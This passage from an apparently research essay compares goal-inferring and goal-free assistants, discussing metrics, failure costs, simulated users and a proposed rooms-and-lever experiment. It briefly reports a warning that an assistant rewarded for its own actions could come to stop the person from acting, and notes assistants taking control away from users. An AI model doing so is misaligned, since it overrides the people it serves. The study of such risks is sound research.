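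For coding, the simplest addition would be sets of problems whose solutions start with the same code. One programmer might want the lowest price in a list, another the average, and a third the number of prices above ten. Each goal would have its own tests, hidden from the assistant. The experimenter could then compare a goal-inferring assistant with Empower on the same half-written program, and would know exactly where the goals diverge. Ellis and colleagues used only competition problems, and they caution that real code often differs in style and difficulty.

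### Success, speed and the price of failure

Success rates are of little use when the person can finish alone. Zhang and colleagues also tested assistants on a grid where a simulated person brings two colored blocks together. Two large language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, gave no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up before the task ended. Measuring time reveals this problem, but the person's success rate might not.

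Speed can mislead in the other direction too. On the obstacle grid, the average step counts left out failures. When the person was at the center and every cell was a possible goal, inference took fewer steps than empowerment (2.27 versus 4.80) but succeeded less often (50% versus 100%).

To combine the two, we have to put a price on failure. Suppose a failed trial costs as much as $F$ steps. If a method succeeds with probability $p$ and takes $s$ steps when it does, its average cost is $ps + (1-p)F$. Inference and empowerment cost the same when

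$$F = \frac{p_E s_E - p_I s_I}{p_E - p_I}$$

At the center, the formula gives (4.80 − 1.135) / 0.5, or about 7 steps. The next table applies it to Du and colleagues' published results. By this measure, inference does better below each threshold and empowerment does better above it.

| Where the person starts and what inference considers | Tie with empowerment by counting | Tie with empowerment by variance |
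|---|---|---|
| Center, every cell | 7 steps | 11 steps |
| Center, two cells, goal missing | 7 steps | 11 steps |
| Corner, every cell | 13 steps | 53 steps |
| Corner, two cells, goal missing | 14 steps | 65 steps |

If a failure is scored as 10 steps, counting beats inference at the center but loses in the corner. If it is scored as 1,000 steps, the experiment's time limit, empowerment wins in every row. With a short, correct list of goals, inference beats both forms of empowerment however failures are scored, because it never failed and was faster. The corner figures are rough, since they depend on only eight to ten failures per 100 trials.

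A penalty of 7 steps seems far too low for someone who remains trapped, but it could be right for a bad code suggestion that a programmer can dismiss with one key. Studies should therefore report the penalty at which the ranking changes, so that readers can compare it with the one they would choose. They should also plot the share of people who have reached their goal by each step, because that curve includes failures.

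### Effort, worst cases and harm

Measures of effort count what the person still has to do, such as placing blocks or reading and typing code, so they can reward an assistant for taking over. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training an assistant only on the reward from its own actions could give it a reason to stop the person from acting. A benchmark that scored assistants by their share of the work would create a similar problem. How often people accept suggestions is also a poor measure of usefulness because, as Ellis and colleagues point out, a suggestion can look good enough to accept and still introduce a bug.

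An average success rate can hide goals that an assistant never helps with, so results for each goal matter too. However, the worst result is very noisy. If an assistant succeeds 90% of the time on each of 25 goals, and the experimenter runs 20 trials per goal, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one goal will score 75% or lower by luck. The average of the worst tenth of goals is steadier, and new trials on those goals can show whether the weakness is real.

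To measure harm from wrong help, the experimenter needs to know how the same person would have done alone. Suppose an assistant saves her 5 steps in 90% of tasks and adds 30 in the rest. It saves 1.5 steps per task on average but makes one task in ten much longer. The experimenter should report the share of tasks that the assistant slowed down and by how much.

A benchmark that measures only speed can miss harm that doesn't slow the person down. Puig and colleagues tested a version of their household assistant that had no reason to put back objects it had wrongly picked up. It was only slightly worse on speed, but it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

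### Measuring the person's control

An experimenter could measure a person's control by calculating their empowerment, but this would favor an assistant trained to maximize empowerment. The comparison needs a measure that neither approach has used as its objective.

One possible measure is how an assistant treats people. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) score chatbots on six behaviors that they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape the future by acting in her environment. For each behavior, a language model wrote 3,000 user messages, and automatic filtering reduced these to 500. The chatbot answers each message once, and a second language model scores the answer, starting from 10 points and deducting some for each listed fault. In one test, a student asks for help working out a statistics problem without being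 given the answer, and a chatbot that gives the answer loses 7 points.

| Behavior | Average over 25 models |
|---|---|
| Respecting the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Twelve older models scored below 10% on asking questions, while GPT-5, Grok-4 and some of the other newest models tested scored between 62% and 81%. Anthropic's models did best overall but had the lowest score for respecting unusual values, 25.1%. All of these models have since been superseded, so the scores are better evidence of how much the behaviors can vary than of how current assistants behave.

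Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the responses. The language model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, which suggests that people differ considerably over what supports agency.

The benchmark can't settle the choice between goal inference and goal-free help. It scores a single reply and doesn't check what the person can do afterwards. It also treats asking about the user's intentions as support for agency, so an assistant like Empower would score badly on that part even if it left every decision to the programmer. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating the scores as targets. The benchmark would be more useful for finding out how a language-based assistant takes control away from people than for ranking the two approaches.

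A more direct test of control changes the person's goal halfway through a task without telling the assistant. If she can still reach the new goal quickly, the assistant has left her in a good position to change her mind. An assistant that has built everything around her old goal will do badly, even if it was right about that goal. This test will probably favor goal-free help, so the experimenter should report its results separately and change goals about as often as people do in real use.

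### When simulated people mislead

Researchers have worried about simulated partners since at least 2019, when Carroll and colleagues published *On the Utility of Learning About Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, the source of the Overcooked kitchens used in later studies. Laidlaw and colleagues cite its warning that an assistant may do badly with real people if it misunderstands how they communicate. Their own Minecraft experiments also found that models which simply maximize reward predict people poorly.

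People may also act differently once an assistant is present. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model to imitate people building alone, its prediction error was 2.11 for people building alone and 2.15 for people with an assistant. Training on games with an assistant reduced the error for people with an assistant to 2.06, and training on both kinds of game reduced it to 1.99. These differences are small and come from only five people's data, but they suggest that a simulated human should learn from people receiving help.

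In the newer household experiments, the best assistant from Zhang and colleagues achieved a speedup of 19.1% with simulated people, compared with 17.7% when Gemini-3-Flash inferred the goals. The order reversed with 12 real people, where their assistant achieved 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash 23.4%. Their model before training gave only about 2% to 3% in both settings. The simulation correctly showed that both assistants were far better than the untrained model, but it can't be trusted to rank two assistants whose results are this close.

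The reversal was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but this doesn't mean the two assistants were equally good. If the test compared the 12 participants' averages, the results are compatible with anything from a 3-point lead for Zhang and colleagues' assistant to a 10-point lead for Gemini.

A simulated person can also bias the comparison. If she follows the same planner that the assistant uses to predict her, goal inference will look better than it should. The bias favors goal-free assistance if she instantly notices and uses every path that opens, as on the obstacle grid. An experimenter should test both assistants with several models of the person, including some that neither assistant was trained with. If the ranking of the assistants depends on the model, only an experiment with real people can settle which is better.

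### A protocol for finding the crossing point

This experiment extends the corridor example. A person has to fetch an object from one of 20 or 200 rooms, all locked. The assistant sees her set off and has time either to open three doors or to pull a lever that opens a random share κ of all the doors. If her door is still locked when she arrives, she can force it, which takes 20 seconds. The experimenter can change this penalty for failure.

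The simulated part uses every combination of these settings:

- 20 or 200 rooms
- κ of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1
- the true room missing from the candidate set 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the time
- one action for the assistant, or a second chance if it was wrong
- a person who walks straight to the room, one who often slips, or one who first goes to the wrong room because she misremembers where the object is
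- a bystander present or absent

That makes 480 settings. With 400 games in each, chance would typically move a success rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Assistants that have to learn should have ten separate training runs, with 40 games from each, because some runs turn out better than others. The comparison should include both empowerment by counting and ESR on the goal-free side, along with all the baselines from the previous section.

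The experimenter adjusts how much the person's path reveals, to separate the number of goals from their ambiguity. Suppose that, with either 20 or 200 rooms, the inferring assistant keeps its 80% success rate from the ten-door example whenever the right room is on its list. If the right room is missing in a share $m$ of games, an inferring assistant that always opens the three doors it ranks most likely succeeds in a share $0.8(1-m)$ of games. A goal-free assistant pulls the lever and succeeds in a share κ. The table gives the goal-free assistant's predicted lead in percentage points when the assistant can act only once.

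| Share of doors the lever opens | Never missing | Missing 20% | Missing 40% | Missing 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +20 | +36 | +52 | +68 |
| 80% | 0 | +16 | +32 | +48 |
| 60% | −20 | −4 | +12 | +28 |
| 40% | −40 | −24 | −8 | +8 |
| 20% | −60 | −44 | −28 | −12 |

The main plot would have $m$ on the horizontal axis and κ on the vertical axis, with a line where the two assistants tie. Goal-free help does better above the line. The predicted line falls straight from κ = 0.8, when the goal is never missing, to κ = 0.32, when it is missing 60% of the time. Separate lines for 20 and 200 rooms would test the scaling argument, since the tasks differ only in the number of rooms.

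An inferring assistant with an expected-value rule can also pull the lever. If it trusts its list completely, it expects 80% success from its top three doors and pulls the lever only when κ is higher than that. Goal-free help then wins only between the sloping line and κ = 0.8. If the assistant knows how often its list is incomplete, it makes the better choice everywhere, and goal-free help can at best tie. For a real test, the rate of missing goals should differ between training and testing, so that the assistant's estimate may be wrong.

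Sixty people would then play three of the settings, all with 20 rooms and a lever that opens 60% of the doors. The true room would be missing in 0%, 20% or 60% of games, depending on the setting. People would play with no assistant, the better goal-free assistant from the simulations, the expected-value assistant and one that asks which room they want. With 12 games under each of these four conditions in each setting, each person would play 144 games, which takes about an hour at 25 seconds per game. In two of every 12 games, the goal would change after the assistant has acted. By then, the lever has opened the new room 60% of the time, but three doors chosen for the old goal include it only about 12% of the time.

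The other ten games measure ordinary success. If the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, 60 participants give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. With 12 participants, the difference would have to be about 22 points for the same chance of detection. The human studies described so far had 10 to 20 participants, so most could have missed differences large enough to matter.

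The strongest result for goal-free help would be a lead of at least 10 points, both in simulation and with people, over the expected-value assistant when that assistant allows for missing goals. A tie would also favor goal-free help if it needed much less computation or training data. A tie line clearly lower for 200 rooms than for 20 would support the claim that inference scales poorly.

Goal inference would be better supported if the expected-value assistant outperformed the goal-free assistant at low κ and matched it at high κ, and if both results held with 200 rooms and with people who make consistent mistakes. If the assistant that asks questions outperformed both, even after counting the time its questions take, designers of similar tasks should let the assistant ask.
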